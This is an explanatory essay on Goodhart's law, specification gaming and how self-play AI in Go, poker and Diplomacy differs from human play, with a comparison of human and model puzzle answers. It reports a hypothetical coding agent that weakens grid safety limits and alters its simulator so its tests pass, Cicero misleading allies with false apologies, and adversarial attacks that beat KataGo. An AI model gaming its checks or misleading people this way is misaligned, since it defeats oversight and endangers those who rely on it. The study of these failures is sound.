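Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once it is made a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, state it formally. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is an error. To represent optimisation, they keep only the options that score above a threshold *m* and raise the threshold. Four things can then happen:

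- With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal heads for its maximum.
- In the benign case the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still heads for its maximum.
- In the weak case the goal's average stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong case the goal falls to its minimum.

Selective universities face something like the benign case. Nearly all the applicants with the very highest marks are good, but small differences in their marks may be a poor guide to who is better.

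This happens if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. For a high threshold, the average of the goal among the remaining options is then approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance, which measures how far they move together. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the goal averages about 80% of the threshold. Pushing the measure up is still worthwhile, although each extra point brings only 0.8 of what people want.

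Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a strong case in which the goal has thin tails, the error has fat tails, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. It resembles an exam in which the students who know least cheat most, and a few cheat on an enormous scale, so the very top marks go to cheats who know almost nothing. As the threshold *m* rises, the average of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where *b* now describes the error's tail and is higher for thinner tails. Doubling the threshold cuts the goal to a quarter when *b* = 3 and to a sixteenth when *b* = 5.

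In this example, a thinner-tailed error makes the decline faster. Earlier work, which assumed that the error was independent of the goal, found that fatter tails made things worse. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, and together they show that the damage depends on which options the errors favour as well as on how large the errors are.

Fat tails reduce the risk in Beale and colleagues' pricing model but increase it in the strong Goodhart case, because different quantities have the fat tails. In the pricing model, ethical and unethical returns have tails of the same shape, so fat tails let ethical strategies win more often. In the strong Goodhart case, only the error has fat tails, so an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. Beale and colleagues get the same result when they give unethical strategies the fatter tail, where an unethical strategy almost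 always wins if the list is long enough.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They think the gap between objective and intention is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, since the website's proxy gave no warning at its peak. The claim about the conditions goes further than the mathematics supports. Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve case is benign however the goal and the error are related, provided the goal varies more than the error. They also call for studies of how common heavy-tailed measures are in real applications.

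Maier and colleagues also stress that training never fully achieves its objective, because a network can represent only some functions, its data are finite and the search stops before it finds the best settings. They count this shortfall as a further gap between what developers intend and what they get. It also makes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems harder to apply to today's systems, because those theorems concern complete optimisation.

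### Objectives that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how close to perfect an objective would have to be to avoid these results. It considers a case in which developers can guarantee that an agent's values match human values almost everywhere. An objective counts as catastrophic if increasing optimisation reduces human value to its lowest possible level, whatever method the optimiser uses.

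In the simplest example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. Turning wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, but a full optimiser still chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of states, a catastrophic objective can pass the developers' test if and only if the test tolerates an error in at least one state. This holds provided that people don't value all states equally and regard none as perfect. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9% of them and still choose the worst. If people do regard some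 states as perfect, a catastrophic objective must be wrong about all of those and one more, so the test can tolerate more errors without letting such an objective pass.

One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe gives each state a probability proportional to *p*(*x*)*e*^(*kg*(*x*)), where *p* is the state's initial probability, *g* is the agent's value for it and *k* is the optimisation pressure. If the four settings start out equally likely and the agent's mistaken value stays the same, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at *k* = 0 to 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99% at *k* = 50.

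When states vary continuously, no degree of accuracy guarantees that an objective is safe to optimise. For any tolerance for small disagreements with the intended objective, and any limit above zero on how often larger ones occur, some catastrophic objective meets both conditions. Adding a very narrow spike of high value at the worst state produces such an objective.

Including every attribute doesn't solve the problem either, because the objective can still weight them wrongly. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant's agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. The agent may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. On the recommendation website, if the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, the agent ends near (10,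 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). That outcome is worth 10.3, less than the 14.1 that came from leaving two attributes out.

These results prove that bad objectives exist, but they don't give the probability that training would produce one. At the junction, the agent's single error led to catastrophe only because it overvalued the crash. If it had overvalued the setting in which only train 2 turns, it would have caused only a delay. Cross and colleagues say that the narrow spike isn't a natural objective, and they expect the most natural ones to be well aligned if the test is strict. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, they would need to know which errors training tends to produce. The theorems do show that a low overall error rate doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since a strong optimiser may seek out the few states where the errors are.

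### How much a safe objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) approaches the same problem by measuring information. It studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. Designers can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The objective is fixed, meaning designers specify it once, before the system learns about its environment.

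They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An untrained network controlling a humanoid robot is useless but almost harmless, because the robot just falls over. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world without regard for what people value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two, so on this account random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

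The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a software change accepted. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but there may be far too many tricks to list in advance.

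The main theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about what people want:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *v*).

*V* is the safety threshold, and *v* is slightly above the value that an arbitrary objective would produce. *D* is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are, equal to *V* log(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log[(1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*)]. *p* is the best chance a capable system would have of bringing about any one outcome it aimed for, averaged over possible environments. If *p* is small, most outcomes on a list of good ones will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

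Suppose *V* is 0.5, *v* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is less than many digital photographs. Marklund and colleagues arrive at prohibitive sizes by assuming that good outcomes are far rarer. They suggest that specifying one complete outcome might take terabytes, and that an objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

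The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. People and trained models both generalise much better than that. Marklund and colleagues address this by sorting outcomes into groups that each have a single value. They argue that the bound stays large, but only by assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" doesn't fit that assumption, since some version of it is nearly always attainable. For such a group *p* would be close to 1, and so would the multiplier 1/*p*. The theorem is strongest as a warning about objectives that treat every outcome separately.

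### Changing the objective along the way

In all these models, outcomes are better if people can revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. On the website it equals 1/(2*s*), so an attribute at 1 has a sensitivity of 0.5 and an attribute at 7 has one of 0.07. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, true value is guaranteed to rise for a while, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources. The designers must then change the proxy before the sensitivities even out, so the agent mustn't change the world faster than they can respond.

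A combined method does better still. At each stage the designers name only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others constant. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), they could first name revenue and diversity. The agent moves both to 5, which makes the site worth 18. Next they name engagement and well-being, which the agent also moves to 5. The site reaches its best state, worth 20, although the proxy never contained more than two attributes.

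Holding the omitted attributes constant without changing the proxy would also have been safe but useless. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the budget doesn't allow revenue and engagement to rise together, so the site stays at 16.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry out the combined method. It requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and they use proxies because they can't do this. A simpler method is to optimise a proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to construct a better one. People then need to judge only whether life is improving, but that can also be hard, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. They must also be able to switch the system off. Marklund and colleagues regard continual updating as promising, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

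### Limiting the search

The other remedy is to keep the objective and optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline, where λ is the optimisation pressure. They proved that if some of the baseline policies may turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and pressure beats the baseline, however little information designers can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

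The law doesn't imply that every proxy has a level of optimisation that helps. The penalty leads to the same formula that Cross and colleagues use, with λ in place of *k*, so it also applies to the railway junction. If the four settings start out equally likely, average human value is 0.5 with no pressure, 0.49 at a pressure of 1 and 0.26 at 10. Average value falls from the start, so the best amount of optimisation for that objective is none.

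Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With 1,000 actions and *q* at 10%, it picks from the best 100, so any single action has at most a 1% chance of being chosen. A maximiser would always choose a loophole that ranked first. If an agent had the wrong value for one of the 1,024 settings of ten switches, a quantilizer with the same *q* would choose that setting about once in a hundred tries.

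Quantilizers protect less well when bad actions are common among the highest-scoring ones. Beale and colleagues recorded the share of the 200 highest-scoring strategies in their simulated lists that were unethical. A quantilizer with *q* at 2% would pick an unethical strategy at the same rate. When scores had thin tails and unethical strategies had both advantages, the rate was 38.6%, compared with 86.8% for the maximiser and 10% for a random choice. When the tails were fatter and unethical strategies had only a higher average, it was 21.3%, slightly above the maximiser's 20.4%, so the quantilizer would have given no protection.

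Limiting the search also has a drawback, because an option at the top of the list may really be better. In the bus example, only a wide search would find timetable D, which was an improvement, and a quantilizer can't distinguish such an option from a loophole. The right *q* depends on how many of the high-scoring options are bad, which people may have to find out by inspecting them. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators rank a large sample of pricing strategies by apparent return and inspect the top ones by hand.

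## Games: how machine play differs from expert play

In games, people can usually tell whether a strange answer from a wide search is an improvement or a loophole. The rules of Go, chess or poker define winning exactly, and winning is what the players want, so an odd move that wins more often is a better move. People and programs also face the same positions with the same legal options. Tournament records preserve millions of human moves, and a strong program can estimate the chance of winning after each one, including moves made decades before the program existed.

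### How a Go program chooses a move

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, works. Its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position.

KataGo combines the two using Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the network estimates who is winning, and the program adds that estimate to the running average for each move that led there. Each pass through these steps is called a visit. The program may make thousands of visits before it plays, and it usually chooses the move it has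 visited most.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 2%. Most early visits go to A, but if the few visits to B lead to better positions, the search returns to B more and more often, and the program ends up playing it.

As the program plays against itself, training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates of the chance of winning move closer to the games' actual results. In similar positions, the network will now give B more than 2%, and the next search starts from there. Small discoveries accumulate over millions of games, and none has to come from a person. But the program plays only against copies of itself, so it practises only in the kinds of situation that arise in those games.

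### Move 37 and the corner patterns

AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then from self-play, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Teachers tell Go players to use this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues interviewed two of its developers about the match. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in London, remembers that the commentator there stopped talking and that the room spent an hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan. David Silver, who led the project, says that the move helped win the game and that players now regard the idea as reasonable.

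One move in one game is weak evidence, since AlphaGo might have won without it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence because it learned without any human games. Go players have refined joseki, the standard sequences for the corners of the board, over centuries. According to Silver, during its 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero rediscovered all the joseki that people play. Later it dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

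This history partly supports the argument for convergence. A program that had never seen a human game arrived at the same corner patterns as people, then went beyond them. This evidence suggests that the patterns are good answers to the problem and not only habits, and that human and machine players were moving in the same direction, with the machine getting further because it could play far more games.

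Much smaller systems have also rediscovered human ideas. Dharna and colleagues describe learning programs that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One method, which accounted for how the opponent would learn, arrived at tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy of cooperating until the other side defects. Another found a form of extortion that human theorists had identified only about a decade earlier.

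### Very large bets

Poker players don't know each other's cards, so a good strategy has to include bluffs. Libratus, which defeated leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, learned by counterfactual regret minimisation. A program using this method plays against itself, adds up how much more each alternative would have earned at each decision, and shifts towards the alternatives with the highest totals. In a two-player game, its strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat on average.

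Poker professionals usually bet between a quarter of the pot and all of it. With $100 in the pot, an adventurous player might bet $150, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Its co-creator Noam Brown recalls opponents with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes trying to decide whether to call. The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them a list each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day.

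A simplified example shows why such a bet can be right. Suppose the pot is $100, the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and the opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. If the bet is $100, the opponent must call half the time, or bluffing would be profitable. The unbeatable hand then earns $100 plus half of $100, or $150 on average. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent needs to call only about once in a hundred times, and the same hand earns about $199 on average. Bluffs must also make up a third of the bettor's bets at the smaller size and nearly half at the larger.

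Brown says that good players had ignored these overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. The strategy works only with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs, which is hard to find by trying a few large bets. High-stakes players now overbet much more.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate, then reveal their troop movements simultaneously. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, which plays a version without messages, and Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates in English. Both systems learned partly from human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described the systems' strategies to Dharna and colleagues.

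In Diplomacy, Germany is traditionally an army power. When the AI Diplodocus played Germany, it built fleets early and used them to attack Scandinavia. This left it very vulnerable to a French attack from the west, because fleets could hardly defend Germany, but most French players saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets and didn't attack. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build units. It moved into areas that were easier to defend, later retook the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

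Cicero's developers designed it to send only messages that matched its plans, because players who lie tend to lose the trust of others. When it planned to betray an ally, it generated honest messages about the plan, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often forgave it if it had not used the excuse before.

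Cicero's silence followed the wording of the honesty rule but misled the other player, so it resembles a loophole. It is weaker evidence that AI optimises in unfamiliar ways, because the silence resulted from two design decisions. Zijlstra thinks the apology came from the training data, since people write such things after failing to reply.

### Attitude to risk and skill

Zijlstra has adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas. When under attack, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres, which helped him match the program's results for much of one tournament. But he won't play its full German opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. He thinks experienced players learn to hang back until they know who is friendly, which makes their results more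 consistent.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning favours strategies with high average rewards, while people give more weight to the worst outcomes and keep a safety margin. The two drivers choosing a road to the airport differed in the same way, although they agreed about the journey times. Zijlstra's refusal also comes from his attitude to risk, since he understands the opening and expects it to do better on average. His caution may even be right for him, because a program's training averages over a huge number of games, whereas a person may have one tournament that matters.

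A program can look bolder than a person because it is more skilled. Suppose a Go player can settle a fight for a 70% chance of winning, or leave it open and win only if they calculate it correctly. A program that calculates correctly 95% of the time should leave the fight open, while a person who does so 60% of the time should settle it. Each choice gives that player the best chance of winning, so the difference comes from skill and not from a different aim.

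Some evidence suggests that this happens in real games. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. Leela Zero, another self-play program, kept slightly more of these connected fights open than professionals did after 2016, and those professionals kept more open than their predecessors. In balanced positions, people also made more errors as the fights accumulated. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle vulnerable groups early because their working memory is limited. This is plausible, but the game records can't test it directly. Beginners' games, which are crowded with fights, score highest of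 all, so a high score doesn't indicate strong play.

Machines sometimes keep a safety margin. A Go program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing from winning by more points, so when it is ahead it may sacrifice points to make the win more certain. Whether a program looks reckless or timid depends on its objective and on how well it can calculate the moves that follow.

### What professionals did with the discoveries

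The largest study of how people responded is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The quality score is

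100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. A player whose move gives a 52% chance where KataGo's gives 55% scores 97.

Each game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not previously played in the database. A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that leaves them at move 20 scores 40.

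The quality of Go players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. The novelty of their moves rose sharply at about the same time. The table combines estimates of average move quality, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. The estimates are in percentage points relative to ordinary moves made before superhuman programs existed.

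| Period | Ordinary moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved more than known moves, by about 1.1 points compared with 0.6, but the average novel move was still slightly worse than the average known one. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to better decisions than known moves did, which is true only of the improvement.

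Shin and colleagues tested whether players could have produced these results by memorising KataGo-like moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Adding 600,000 machine moves to the earlier records hardly changed the trend in novelty. Memorising moves therefore can't explain all of these results, but none of the tests rules out that players memorised general ideas.

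The 60% figure for moves that differed from KataGo's choice overstates the disagreement, because a position may have several moves of nearly equal value. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a separate study of 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019, estimated how much professionals' moves reduced their chance of winning. Before February 2017, when the first open program of this kind became available, the average professional move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 30%. Players made fewer large errors, and their worst mistake in each game became smaller.

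None of this proves that AI caused the improvement. The programs could have influenced every professional, so there was no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty then improved the moves. Their quality score also depends on KataGo's evaluations, so a player who merely copies the moves it rates highly will score higher even if some of those ratings are wrong. Choi and colleagues' finding that younger players gained more does support a causal effect, since younger players were probably quicker to start training with the programs.

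The timing is less clear for style than for quality. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals began to keep more connected fights open around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, when earlier search programs were appearing. The trend peaked between 2016 and 2019. They also cite research in which players converged on fewer patterns, so leaving the old sequences earlier does not necessarily make games more varied overall.

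### Teaching machine strategies to people

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn what a program has discovered. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for strategic concepts inside AlphaZero, a self-play program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, then chose positions that illustrated it well.

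Chess grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these positions, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's recommended continuation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as showing that grandmasters could apply selected concepts after only a few examples. With so few puzzles, practice or easier questions could account for part of any gain. The experimenters also chose concepts that seemed teachable, so the result doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero does.

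In an experiment first released in 2025, Brinkmann and colleagues studied what happens when people then have to teach each other. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of positions joined by links, and each link added to or subtracted from their score. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

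The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were reinforcement learning programs. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to watch, copied that player's moves and then tried for themselves. They didn't know which players were programs.

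In 14 of the 15 populations without machines, nobody found the better strategy. In all 15 mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of them it survived to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the later players in the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, so they had understood the idea as well as copied the moves.

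The programs had practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation had practised on six, but the amount of practice was not the only difference. People took paths with three losses much less often than random choices would have, so they were avoiding the answer. The programs began with the same short-sighted strategy as people but gave it up later in training, much as AlphaGo Zero had given up some of the human corner patterns.

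The designers built this task to produce such a difference. They removed the roughly 9% of networks in which the short-sighted strategy did better. In pilot studies, they found that people discovered simpler strategies unaided and could not pass on more complicated ones. Players could also see each demonstrator's average score. The experiment shows that some machine discoveries can enter human culture, but its conditions may be uncommon outside the laboratory.

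### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

Professionals have learned to play better from programs that lose to strategies a beginner could handle. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, giving it unlimited queries to KataGo's network and having it learn from games against a fixed copy. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won over 97% of games against a version of KataGo making 4,096 visits per move, which is much stronger than any person.

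In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring, then surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. More search helps, but even with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

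A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the method to beat several more leading programs.

KataGo's only objective was to win, and it failed because it misjudged the position. The mistake is very unlike a human one, since even an amateur who knows far less about Go can see that the ring of stones is in danger and can explain to a beginner how to save it.

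Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness.

| Defence | Against the original adversary | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start some of KataGo's practice games from ring positions | Almost always wins | Loses 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Train KataGo and adversaries against each other for nine rounds | Wins nearly all games | Loses 42% at 65,536 visits to one adversary, and 81% at 512 visits to another |
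| Replace the type of neural network | Loses 2.5% at 512 visits | Loses 78% at 65,536 visits |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that make little difference to a person. One unrelated attack led KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position would prevent it from recapturing. The defences made the programs harder to beat but did not make them safe. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' plain-language account, reports that the new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

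Changing the network ruled out one popular explanation, that the usual type of network focuses too much on small areas of the board. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. If both copies of a program treat a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so no game corrects the error. Self-play freed AlphaGo Zero from human habits, but it also deprived the program of opponents that played differently. Tseng and colleagues suggest training programs against more varied opponents, or finding ways to generate many more attacks efficiently, since stopping any one known attack is easy.

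In ordinary play, programs remain well ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. In his first win he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights and securing territory, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). By contrast, an expert who knew about the ring could give the program a nine-stone advantage and still win.

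### Where the rules run out

Even Go's written rules do not fully match what players mean by winning. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a version of KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. It secured one corner, scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory and waited for KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game. Two people would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules leave them on the board, and KataGo earns no points for an area that contains them. The adversary therefore won under the rules it was given, though most players would not accept its method as a win.

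The researchers could close this gap with one extra rule about when KataGo may pass, because they knew exactly what a proper win looked like. Hospitals and banks have no such rulebook to correct, and they can't let a program practise on millions of exact copies of their patients or customers, as a Go program practises on exact copies of the board. Diplodocus could abandon England and recover it later without harming real people. That is a brilliant manoeuvre in a game, where the score reflects all of its consequences.

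## Experiments that give people and AI models the same problem

Games make it hard to separate a player's preferences from its skill, because an unusual move by a Go program is often just a better one. Puzzles with several equally good answers avoid this problem. If people and models can all solve such a puzzle but favour different answers, the difference isn't due to skill.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, used 270 such puzzles, each with between three and eight correct answers. There were five types:

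- Arithmetic: combine four given numbers to make 24.
- Maze: find a shortest path from start to goal.
- Rooks: place tokens on a board so that no two share a row or column.
- Minesweeper: pick a hidden square that the clues prove to be safe, or to hold a mine.
- Sudoku: pick an empty cell where a given digit can legally go.

The researchers recruited American adults online and kept the results of 521. Of these, 104 tried the 100 main puzzles, and the other 417 tried puzzles presented differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each puzzle 100 times. People solved 90.5% of the main puzzles and the models at least 98%. The researchers discarded the wrong answers and compared which correct answers each group gave.

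### How widely the answers spread

They measured the spread with normalised entropy. If a puzzle has *k* correct answers and *p*(*j*) is the share of correct responses that gave answer *j*, this is

−Σ *p*(*j*) log₂ *p*(*j*) ÷ log₂ *k*.

It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the responses divide evenly. Here are four ways 100 responses could divide between four correct answers.

| Responses for each answer | Normalised entropy |
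|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 |
| 55, 20, 15, 10 | 0.84 |
| 86, 14, 0, 0 | 0.29 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

People averaged 0.82, close to the second row, while GPT averaged 0.29, as in the third row. People spread their answers more widely than any model did on all five types of puzzle.

| Puzzle type | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
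| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Part of the gap may exist because the study compares a crowd with an individual. The human figures come from 104 people who each solved a puzzle once, while each model's figures come from one model that solved it 100 times. A person who was given the same Sudoku a hundred times might also settle on a favourite cell. The study provides some evidence for this, because when people solved a puzzle and then a rotated or reflected version of it, their two answers were more closely related than a model's were. That could come from personal habit or from the influence of the first puzzle, but in either case one person's answers would vary less than a crowd's.

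For some practical purposes, it makes sense to compare a crowd with a single model, because one model may advise millions of people. A thousand drivers choosing for themselves among four equally short routes will spread out. If they all ask a model that answers as GPT did on Sudoku, nearly all of them will take the same road and cause a traffic jam, even though that road is as good a choice for each driver as the others.

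The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. The study's main measure of distance is the smallest share of responses that would have to change for two groups to match. This distance was 0.54 between people and GPT, 0.45 between people and Claude, and 0.46 between people and Gemini, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 between pairs of models.

On this measure, two models could be close to each other but far from people even if all three had the same favourite answer, because the models might just choose it more often. Wang, Insulla and Montanari therefore added a correlation that doesn't depend on how strongly a group concentrates on its favourites. It was 0.66 to 0.73 between models and 0.45 to 0.53 between people and models, so people's favourites do differ from the models', but they overlap. Each model's most common answer was also the most common human answer on 43% of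 puzzles. Each puzzle has three to eight answers, so unrelated favourites would match on between an eighth and a third of puzzles. In arithmetic, however, the models differed from one another about as much as they differed from people.

These results suggest that the models only partly picked up human preferences from the human text they learned from. Their later training may be one reason. The researchers cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human ratings made a model's output less varied. If training rewards only the quality of each answer, a model can score just as well by always giving the same good one. The study didn't test this explanation. It also used the companies' default sampling settings, and different settings can make a model's answers more or less varied.

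### Difficulty and presentation

People and models found different types of puzzle hard. The researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how many tokens of reasoning models produced before answering. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest type for the models but easier than average for people.

Within one type of puzzle, those that were harder for people were mostly harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as between models. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models was negative, at −0.51 to −0.32, because the large differences between arithmetic and mazes outweighed the similarity within each type. A longer maze is harder for both, but a person can see much of the route at a glance, while a model that is good at arithmetic may have to work through the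 maze square by square.

Changes in presentation affected people and the models differently. In one test, the researchers drew a gold outline around about half of the correct squares and an equal number of wrong ones, so the outlines gave no help. In another, they flipped the board horizontally, vertically, or both. Both changes strongly affected the models' choices. People reacted less to the outlines, and were affected by a related puzzle they had just solved. The order of the numbers in an arithmetic puzzle made almost no difference to either group.

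The effect of reflection suggests that the models' favourites depend partly on where an answer is on the page. Someone who always scans from the top left and takes the first legal square will pick a different square after the board is reflected. But the test was easier for people to pass, because their answers on Minesweeper and Sudoku were already spread almost evenly and they had few favourites that a reflection could change. The test with related puzzles also differed between the groups, since people saw the puzzles one after the other and the models saw both in one picture.

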